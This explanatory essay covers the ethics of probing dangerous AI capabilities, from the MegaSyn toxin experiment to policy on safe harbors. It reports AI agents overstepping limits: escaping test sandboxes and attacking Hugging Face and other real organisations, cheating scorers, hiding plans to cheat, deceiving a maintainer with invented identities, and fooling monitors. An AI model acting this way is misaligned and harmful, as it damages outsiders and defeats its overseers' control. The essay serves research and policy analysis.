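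In his slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, reproduces the opening of an article he published with three co-authors in 2022. The company's staff had spent decades using computers to improve health, and they write of misuse, "The thought had never previously struck us." To prepare the talk, they reversed MegaSyn's penalty for toxicity and steered the program towards compounds resembling the nerve agent VX.

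In less than six hours, an AI drug discovery system proposed 40,000 molecules, including VX and many other known chemical warfare agents. The researchers had not entered VX's exact structure, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) confirms that nobody made any of the molecules. Their toxicity is therefore only a prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug research, takes the experiment as proof that someone can easily redirect a drug-design program towards poisons, but not as proof that these particular structures are poisonous.

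Ekins and his colleague Fabio Urbina wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program, and decided not to narrow down the list or test anything on it. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe told Scientific American that they were right to stop, because once they had shown the threat was real, "their obligation was not to push it any further." Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, thought the work showed less than that. She said past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what works in theory may fail in practice, and she considered it too early to regulate on this evidence.

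von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, goes further. He says that almost anyone who has designed drugs by computer knows that a program built to avoid toxicity can also seek it. A chemical weapon also has to be practical to manufacture and stable enough to store and use without lasting too long, and these models do not predict such things reliably. States that want nerve agents already have VX, and existing antidotes should work against new agents of the same type. He expects the publicity to produce rules that hinder honest chemists and stop no determined government.

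The experiment drew attention, and within months Ekins had spoken to the White House and to the Australia Group, through which countries coordinate controls on exports that could contribute to chemical and biological weapons. He also had a phone call from the FBI. He later became less sure that he should have run the experiment. In his slides he notes that publishing increased engagement with the issue of misuse, then asks, "but should it have even happened?" He now recommends weighing benefits against risks before starting such work.

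### The case for looking

Supporters of exploration argue that hidden dangers will be discovered anyway, that defenders need to know about them first, and that without tests nobody would have any warning.

There is good evidence that dangers come to light even when developers don't deliberately explore them. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a model that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a behaviour researchers discovered only after the model's release. It also describes a model that found ways to cheat the scoring of its programming work. When the developer trained it not to make plans to cheat, it learned to disguise them. Nobody had set out to build either behaviour. People have also repeatedly published "uncensored" versions of open-weight models, so the exploration happens whether or not the developer takes part.

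The premise that dangers would come to light anyway is weaker for capabilities that take money and expertise to bring out. Even if such a danger would eventually be discovered, that may take years, and defenders can use the time. If an experiment reveals the danger sooner, its supporters have to show that the knowledge helps defenders more than the lost time hurts them.

Advance knowledge of a dangerous capability is more useful when defenders can act on it. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that developers must identify the most worrying capabilities before they can write targeted tests, secure the tools and leave harmless research alone. They recommend assessing what a model can do, such as making a virus more transmissible, instead of checking it against a list of named pathogens. A list misses new combinations and can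 give a false sense of security. The redesigned toxins that Microsoft's researchers generated were useful because the makers of DNA-screening software needed examples that slipped through before they could write a patch. A warning is much less useful to a hospital that cannot replace its old computers.

The claim that there can be no warning without a test is too strong. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends scenario analysis, structured expert judgement and the probabilistic methods that engineers use for nuclear plants, none of which requires making a model more dangerous. But these methods produce estimates, which people find easier to dismiss than demonstrations. Drug designers could have worked out on paper what MegaSyn might do, and if von Csefalvay is right most of them had, but the White House took an interest only after MegaSyn generated 40,000 molecules.

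Testing can also be useful when it finds no danger. Pannu and colleagues note that if most biological AI models turned out to lack the capabilities people fear, biosecurity specialists would learn a great deal. Governments could then leave those models alone.

### The case against looking

Opponents object that testing a model for dangerous capabilities can itself create or worsen the hazard, that the results leak, and that developers treat a clean result as permission to release the model.

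The hazard a test adds depends on how far it goes beyond what attackers could do themselves. OpenAI's altered gpt-oss models probably added little, because anyone with enough money could make their own from the public weights. An altered version of a stronger closed model would add more, as long as outsiders could reach the original only through the company's filters and account checks. A copy without refusals and with extra training in biology would be among the most dangerous things a thief or dishonest employee could steal.

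Dangerous information can leak without anyone releasing the model. MegaSyn's users mainly learned that the idea worked, and a reader can learn that from a headline. Wallace and colleagues published only an outline of their training, judging that openness was worth the little help it might give attackers. Published accounts also become training text for later models, and O'Brien worries about this with the reports on the Hugging Face attack. The people who choose to do such experiments are likely to be the least worried about them, which is a reason not to let them judge the risk alone.

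The objection about clean results is the hardest for supporters to answer, because OpenAI used its results in this way. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models have a dangerous capability, and testing catches 14 of them with no false alarms. The other 86 models would have clean results, but 6 of them would be dangerous.

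If the developers would otherwise have released all 100 without testing, the tests reduce dangerous releases from 20 to 6. If they would have held all 100 back until they understood them better, the tests increase dangerous releases from none to 6, and also allow the release of 80 harmless models. Supporters and opponents of exploration may therefore agree about how good the tests are but disagree about their value, because they expect developers without test results to act differently. Competition between companies makes releasing without tests the more likely alternative, which strengthens the supporters' case. The open-weight release of gpt-oss was less inevitable, since OpenAI could have kept selling access to closed models.

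Comparing each new model with existing ones can also let danger build up in small steps, since each developer can show that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well. Pannu and colleagues would require developers to set thresholds before testing and say what they will do if a model crosses one. This makes a bad result harder to explain away, but it doesn't help if the test misses the danger.

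### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Opponents often compare this work to gain-of-function research on viruses, in which scientists alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new species. In 2011 two laboratories announced that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that passed between ferrets through the air. Supporters of the flu research said it would show which mutations to watch for in wild birds, while critics said an accident could start the pandemic the researchers were trying to prevent.

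AI researchers use the same justification when they say that they must create a small version of a failure to learn how to stop it. The comparison with gain-of-function research does not fit everything called capability testing. Measuring what a finished model can do is closer to studying a virus found in a bat. Worst-case training is literally gain of function, although in the gpt-oss study most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and making better use of a web browser, and only some from new ability.

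The ethics of the virus experiments depend heavily on whether the hazard would exist without them. A particular altered virus might never arise in nature. Many more people are working towards AI capabilities, because companies earn money by making models better at biology and programming. Defenders of the AI experiments say the two cases would be alike if large companies were already designing pathogens and putting them in the water supply. Researchers would then have good reason to make the same pathogens first and look for countermeasures.

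This reply works for abilities that companies are building anyway, but not for every trait someone might study. Some people who accept experiments on deception would refuse to train a model to be sadistic, even to test a detector for sadism, because they doubt anyone would otherwise build one. MegaSyn is a harder case. Von Csefalvay says that everyone in the field knew the trick, while Ekins and his colleagues say that it had not occurred to them in decades of work. Both may be right if specialists could see the trick as soon as someone raised the question. A state weapons programme would have raised it long ago, so such a programme probably learned little from the experiment.

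Containment also differs between viruses and AI models. A virus can infect a laboratory worker and then spread without anyone's help. A model file doesn't spread by itself, but a thief can copy it perfectly, and nobody can recall the copies. An AI agent with tools and a network connection can also act outside its test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face. Researchers can reduce the danger by working with weak models. Many of them defend model organisms on this ground, because a small model that deceives a weak overseer could not do much if it escaped. But weak models are a less reliable guide to strong ones.

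Scientists usually have to make and test a protein or genome that an AI has designed to learn whether it works, and Pannu and colleagues warn that doing this with dangerous designs risks an accident. They report that the American government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which measure the same ability on something harmless. Most of OpenAI's biology tests on gpt-oss were proxies. Proxies are safer because they stop short of the dangerous act, but they leave doubt about whether the model could have completed it.

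It also matters whether an experiment produces a defence. People still dispute how much the bird flu work has helped with surveillance or vaccines. In AI, the work on redesigned toxins led to better screening software, and the sleeper agents gave researchers models for testing detectors. The gpt-oss study informed the company's decision about release but does not protect anyone from other models. The MegaSyn experiment drew attention and led to recommendations, such as checking users' credentials, but did not produce an antidote or a way to detect new agents.

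A second invented example shows how the answers combine. Suppose that a hazard would do 100 units of harm if released, that an experiment has a 1 per cent chance of releasing it, and that the knowledge gained would halve the harm if someone else created the hazard later. If others have a 90 per cent chance of creating it anyway, the experiment reduces expected harm from 90 units to about 46. If they have only a 1 per cent chance, it increases expected harm from 1 unit to about 1.5. If defenders learn nothing from the experiment, it increases expected harm in both cases. The example leaves out the harm of a hazard arriving early, which would count against experiments even where others would soon create the hazard themselves.

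On this view, the comparison with gain-of-function research is a strong objection to creating rare hazards with little prospect of a defence, but a much weaker objection to testing what released models can already do or what an attacker with a modest budget could turn them into.

### Knowing what to remove

The more precisely supporters of restriction want to limit what a model can do, the more they need to explore dangerous capabilities. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* depended on specialists first working out what a weapon-maker would need to know. A developer that knew only that biology was dangerous would have to discard far more training data.

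Developers also need to explore dangerous capabilities to learn whether a restriction worked. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training text to about half their usual size. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the cut. The two did about equally well in biology. If the researchers had left the refusals in place, they might have attributed the refusals' effect to the smaller datasets. *DETER* showed that testing without refusals can also mislead, so developers need worst-case training to find out how long a model's ignorance lasts.

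Sometimes a restriction and the misuse it is meant to prevent use the same component. Anderljung and Hazell want drug-design programs to have a filtered interface, which would need a good predictor of toxicity. Ekins and Urbina used such a predictor in reverse, to find toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. A better predictor would make both the filter and the misuse more effective, so a company that built one for safety would have to guard it.

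Not training a model at all requires the least exploration of dangerous capabilities. Pachocki's proposed limit on predictive accuracy also reduces the need for exploration, but only temporarily, since developers would have to use the models they already have to learn how to monitor stronger ones. Amodei's argument for pacing also depends on this research.

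## Capability tests that harmed outsiders in 2026

In 2026, some of the capability tests that both sides rely on led to attacks on real organisations. During tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, AI agents reached the open internet and tried to break into systems unrelated to the tests.

In the best-documented cases, the testers had deliberately switched off the filters that stop a model from helping with hacking. The barrier between the models and the internet had also failed or never existed, and the models kept going despite signs that their targets were real. The implications for the dispute over exploring dangerous capabilities depend on how much each of these three factors contributed to the harm.

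### OpenAI's July test and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models, including an internal research model it did not plan to release, could exploit software flaws. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent attacks a program and retrieves a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success.

Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. It could install software only through a package service that OpenAI hosted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had not applied the safeguards its customers' models have, because it wanted to know what the models could do without them.

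On 8 July agents got past these barriers through previously unknown flaws in the package service. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that the publicly known model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity. Nearly all the rest came from the research model.

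According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a customer's application on another cloud platform, and later into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Some could not be solved at all. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but their messages show that they expected the scorer to reject flags obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the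 check they were trying to get round.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. On 8 May, in a training run, an agent could not open the online files it needed to complete a spreadsheet and tried to bypass the block on internet access. Other agents succeeded by 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of the activity around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm that staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that it need not be stopped. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings.

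After the attack, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning during tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false, and otherwise should pause the activity. OpenAI is also expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

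### An open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Each model had been looking for a flag in a fictional company's network, which an outside testing firm called Irregular had built. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

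In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 outside systems ran it before the registry removed it about an hour later. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model then used its credentials to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything.

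The review missed a case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems in January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for outside investigators. Anthropic (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work and found no other case as severe.

Other developers had also used Irregular. Meta said that a mistake by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model exploited a flaw in an outside service. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) cites a report that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the systems of an unidentified company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* adds that Meta promised a full account, and that OpenAI had disclosed a similar error in a test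 with Irregular. Irregular denied that any model had escaped a sandbox or done anything sophisticated, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The denial is probably accurate, since the models had no barrier to break, but it does little to excuse Irregular, which supplied the environment.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and resumed both with new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what it now asks of any organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

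- The test should run without internet access by default, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation.
- Under close supervision, the tester should first set the model to look for a way out of the sandbox.
- The tester should confirm that the task has a solution.
- The instructions should tell the model what it may not do ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing what it supposedly cannot do.
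- A monitor should watch the run and end it if the model goes outside the agreed limits.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of them, but others were still paused until they had a manual review or a better monitor.

### The British government's test

In late July, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them over 122 runs. AISI had turned off the developers' hacking filters. The agents worked on virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, but AISI deliberately gave them internet access, which they could use to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that a capable human attacker would also have internet access, so testing without it could underestimate the danger.

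Agents went beyond the test in 10 of the 122 runs, and AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used invented identities to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left accounts behind for later agents to use. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, though some actions had limited effects outside the test. AISI called the Mythos sequence its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

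AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within about an hour. The institute now requires a reason for giving agents internet access and is building monitors that can block an action during a test. It is also checking that tests can be solved in the intended way.

### Agents told never to stop

On 20 October, about 40 AI agents began probing Epoch AI's live website. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian blog post that relays a BleepingComputer report, the company Trajectory Labs had told the agents to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. It wanted to learn what they would do when they could not succeed, and repeatedly told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs said the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

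Epoch AI set up a decoy for the agents and a channel for them to write to its staff. In three hours it received 36,411 requests and 487 messages. Trajectory Labs later moved the experiment to a local copy of the website, but some agents recognised that it was a copy, found the real server and connected to it again.

This test examined the agents' conduct, whereas the July tests measured their ability. There was therefore an obvious reason to use an impossible task and strong pressure to continue. But neither purpose required a live website that belonged to somebody else, and Anthropic had published advice against open connections two months earlier. The agents that left the copy showed that a copy also needs a closed network around it.

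### Safeguards, isolation and conduct

The three best-documented incidents had different kinds of isolation but the same policy on filters:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet connection | Closed, but agents broke through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Filters against hacking | Off on purpose | Off on purpose | Off on purpose |
| Monitor able to stop the run | None | None | None |
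| Time until discovery | 11 days, after earlier alerts | Up to about seven months | About three days |

Switching the filters off removed a protection that would probably have worked. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems in ExploitGym with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic's filters for customers would have blocked the three incidents that it examined in depth, but they would also have prevented the tests, so a tester who wants to measure hacking ability cannot leave such filters on. When Anthropic ran its filters over the records, they were triggered almost at the start, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise.

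A monitor that looks for attempts to leave the test area doesn't have this drawback, because it can ignore attacks on the permitted target. None of the three organisations had one running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, although it had improved its monitoring knowing what had happened. Monitors can also be misled. In Anthropic's results, one that reviews records after the fact flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, apparently because the model's written reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

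Better isolation would have prevented the Irregular incidents, and Anthropic believes this too. It would also have kept AISI's agents away from the public, though the tests would have been somewhat less realistic. The OpenAI case is harder to blame on a careless setting, because the company had tested its sandbox and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. Even so, OpenAI had given agents that were good at finding flaws access to a complicated shared service that it had already seen agents abuse.

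Models in the same conditions behaved differently, which is the strongest evidence that their conduct mattered. In AISI's test, the reported figures imply that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models never did so in 44 runs. The numbers are small, and the runs were not fully independent because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left. At OpenAI, some agents found the others planning the attack and declined to join. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira said that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. An agent without malice can still be dangerous if it treats everything within reach as part of its task.

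In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models had been told that nothing they reached was real. In a later assessment, the company said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

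Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When the internet looked more real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself in the original run usually continued in the repeats, so it may have stopped by chance the first time. Opus 4.7, however, was less likely to continue when it saw clues that an attack was unauthorised.

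Training decisions also affect how models behave. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Employees found the version without these exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. The company now thinks this choice was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

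### Who examined the incidents

Most of the facts come from the organisations that ran the tests. The main exception is the investigation of the OpenAI incident by Wijk and colleagues for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, and describe those agents as often unreliable.

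OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour up to 13 July and could remove non-public information from the report. It did not ask the investigators to judge its safeguards or its response. One reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had imposed "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken credit for an independent inquiry. The investigators say that, apart from exceptions they note, no redaction hid anything important to their conclusions. Their findings about the agents are therefore fairly secure, but outsiders have much less evidence about why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue.

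METR has since called for fuller inquiries that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's remedies address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for at least eight weeks. Toh (2026) argues in the Brennan Center for Justice's *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that the government should examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

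### A leak, a warning or bad engineering

Opponents of exploration can fairly describe these incidents as laboratory leaks, because tests of models' ability to do harm led to break-ins at organisations that had not agreed to any risk. Hacking tests also seem unusually risky. Anthropic says that they favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Its search covered many other kinds of work, but all four severe cases it found were in hacking tests.

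But stopping the tests would not have removed the danger at OpenAI. In May, agents there were getting around restrictions while training on tasks such as completing a spreadsheet. They would probably have kept finding ways out of their sandboxes even if the company had never run ExploitGym, though they might have had less reason to attack Hugging Face. The comparison with gain-of-function research is weaker here because developers were building these models anyway.

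Defenders of testing say it exposed a danger that would otherwise have appeared later, in use. The blog Planned Obsolescence, where one of the investigators wrote about the OpenAI incident, calls it "a major warning shot". The defenders' argument is strongest for models that people use without filters, including open-weight models and the versions of Mythos 5 that Anthropic supplies to selected partners. Ordinary customers might not have encountered the behaviour for a long time, since the normal safeguards suppress much of it.

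The testers deserve less credit than this defence suggests. They were measuring hacking ability and learned about the agents' conduct by accident. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company left the evidence from January unread for about seven months, and started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed an attack that Hugging Face had already made public.

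Poor engineering was to blame for Irregular's open connection and the missing monitors. It was only partly to blame in OpenAI's case, and it doesn't explain why some models carried on when others stopped. Engineering is still the easiest place to start, because a closed network and a monitor protect outsiders from a badly behaved model even if no one understands why it misbehaves.

The facts best support continuing to test under much stricter conditions. Anthropic has already tried one way of doing this, by deliberately training a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating and then giving it simulated scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents. Another language model generated all the responses that appeared to come from the internet, so nobody outside the company was at risk. The cheating model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies, while the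 production models that Anthropic tested did not behave as badly. However, a model may act differently when it suspects a simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real internet.

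## Who may explore and what may be published

Most of the tests that went wrong in 2026 had a developer's permission. Many people look for the same dangers without permission and risk a suspended account or a lawsuit. Anyone who finds a danger must then decide how much to publish, which is a separate question because a discovery can stay private.

### What each group may do

Developers have the most freedom. No federal law in the United States requires a company to seek approval before switching off a model's filters or retraining it to be more dangerous. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the research-protection project Disclose.io, examines ten state measures, four of which are now law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. These laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents, and some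 also require audits, but none requires a developer to get permission for an experiment.

Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI can test any open-weight model, but they need a company's cooperation to see a closed model before release or without its filters. A recent US executive order depends on developers volunteering their models, according to Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that officials have asked companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release and do not plan to publish how they assess the models.

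Contracted testers work under agreements that limit what they can see and disclose. One such tester is FAR.AI, a non-profit led by Adam Gleave that tests models for many leading developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, decide for themselves when to fix a problem, and do not promise to act.

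Academics and hobbyists can do what they like with an open model on their own machines, within its licence and the law. With closed models, what they can do depends on the company's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of most leading companies prohibited the methods that researchers use to find serious flaws. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised other people's pictures.

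Two American laws add to researchers' legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who bypasses a technical lock on copyrighted work. In 2022 the Justice Department said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and it concerns security flaws, so it may not cover someone who asks a chatbot for weapon instructions to see whether it refuses.

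Access can also depend on nationality. According to *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because the Commerce Department had ordered it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Everyone lost access, including researchers with valid accounts and honest purposes.

### The safe harbor proposal

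Longpre and 22 colleagues, including Kapoor and Narayanan, asked AI companies for two safe harbors, which are promises not to punish people who follow agreed rules.

Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue anyone who researches its models in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbor, it would make all reasonable efforts not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it had suspended unfairly. In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid harming users or reading their data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

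Some companies already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as breaking into other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider this the most important thing to change, because a company embarrassed by a finding should not judge the researcher who made it.

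Attackers might call themselves researchers to gain legal protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, so an attacker would gain nothing by claiming it. This is convincing for lawsuits but less convincing for protection against account suspension, because a later review cannot undo a model's explanation of how to make a pathogen. For accounts, they propose that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and answer for any misuse through the accounts they authorise. A company unwilling to share the power to approve researchers could offer a transparent appeals process instead. Advance review brings back the difficulties of checking credentials, though the company under scrutiny would no longer do the checking.

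The proposal covers only civil claims. In some places, knowingly generating certain images is a crime whatever the reason, and Longpre and colleagues think only governments can remove the risk of prosecution.

### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

After seeing a draft of the paper, OpenAI was the first to respond, extending its safe harbor to research on "model vulnerability" and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues thought the wording left some doubt about what the safe harbor protected.

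In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), a company that adopts it promises not to take legal action against researchers, relaxes its terms of service to a limited extent, and supports researchers if someone else pursues a claim. The safe harbor covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a shop whose chatbot runs on another developer's model probably could not authorise tests of the model itself.

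Researchers also asked the United States Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Justice Department and members of Congress wrote in support of protecting AI research. The Office refused the exemption in 2024 because it found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms more than from copyright law. It considers such requests every three years, so the next opportunity is in 2027.

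The new state laws do not help researchers much. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* found that none of the ten measures creates an offence for researchers or gives them a safe harbor. The measures affect researchers indirectly, because a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request. Most of the measures also give the developer no reason to check whether the user has permission to test the system.

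Legal definitions of a cyberattack affect how likely developers are to restrict legitimate security work. A Michigan bill covers any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", which does not distinguish a criminal from a consultant hired to test a company's network. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes authorised tests, but it still lets developers treat those tests as misuse. All of these measures concern disasters, with thresholds such as 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and ordinary security research falls far below them. The worry is that developers will restrict any skill that could in theory lead to a disaster, even though defenders use those skills every day.

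### Reporting what someone has found

A researcher who gets past a model's safeguards may have nowhere to send the finding. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the developer now called SpaceXAI about a method that worked across many kinds of harmful request. He attached partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

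Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for such reports. Both run programmes that pay for findings related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers flaws the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether a researcher who has signed may warn another company whose model has the same flaw. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude these flaws from their security programmes. Google says that fixing them takes long-term work and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no space to describe a method.

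Anthropic opened a freer channel for reporting hacking findings after the government's intervention over Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic does not pay for these findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the hacking and biology channels to outside pressure, since the dangers of biology are no smaller. They also suggest that some companies may stay silent for fear of lawsuits, because a record of a known danger can later help a plaintiff prove negligence.

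In 2025 a group that again included Longpre proposed a common system for reporting AI flaws, described in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). It would have a standard report form, legal and technical protection for people who test in good faith, and a coordination centre to report each flaw to every developer it affects. The centre matters because a method that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others. Computer security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988.

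The group released a working demonstration, FLARE-AI, in July 2026. A reporter must answer six core questions, and the system produces a report that it can send to developers, security bodies and public incident databases. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that a researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms to warn a dozen organisations separately. Only a few organisations have so far agreed to receive reports directly. The system does not accept images of child sexual abuse, and refers anyone who has found them to the authorities.

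A coordination centre would also need developers to cooperate. Leading companies have already agreed to share information about flaws through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue that uncertainty about competition law may deter such legitimate cooperation, and support a bill to reduce that uncertainty.

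Some people skip these channels and break safeguards in public. Some of them argue that restrictions on models give false assurance and that real protection lies in the physical world. The argument for physical protection resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's case for guarding the steps an attacker still has to take. The claim of false assurance goes further than the evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to get past safeguards, which suggests that safeguards can be beaten but that doing so takes some effort.

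### When information is the hazard

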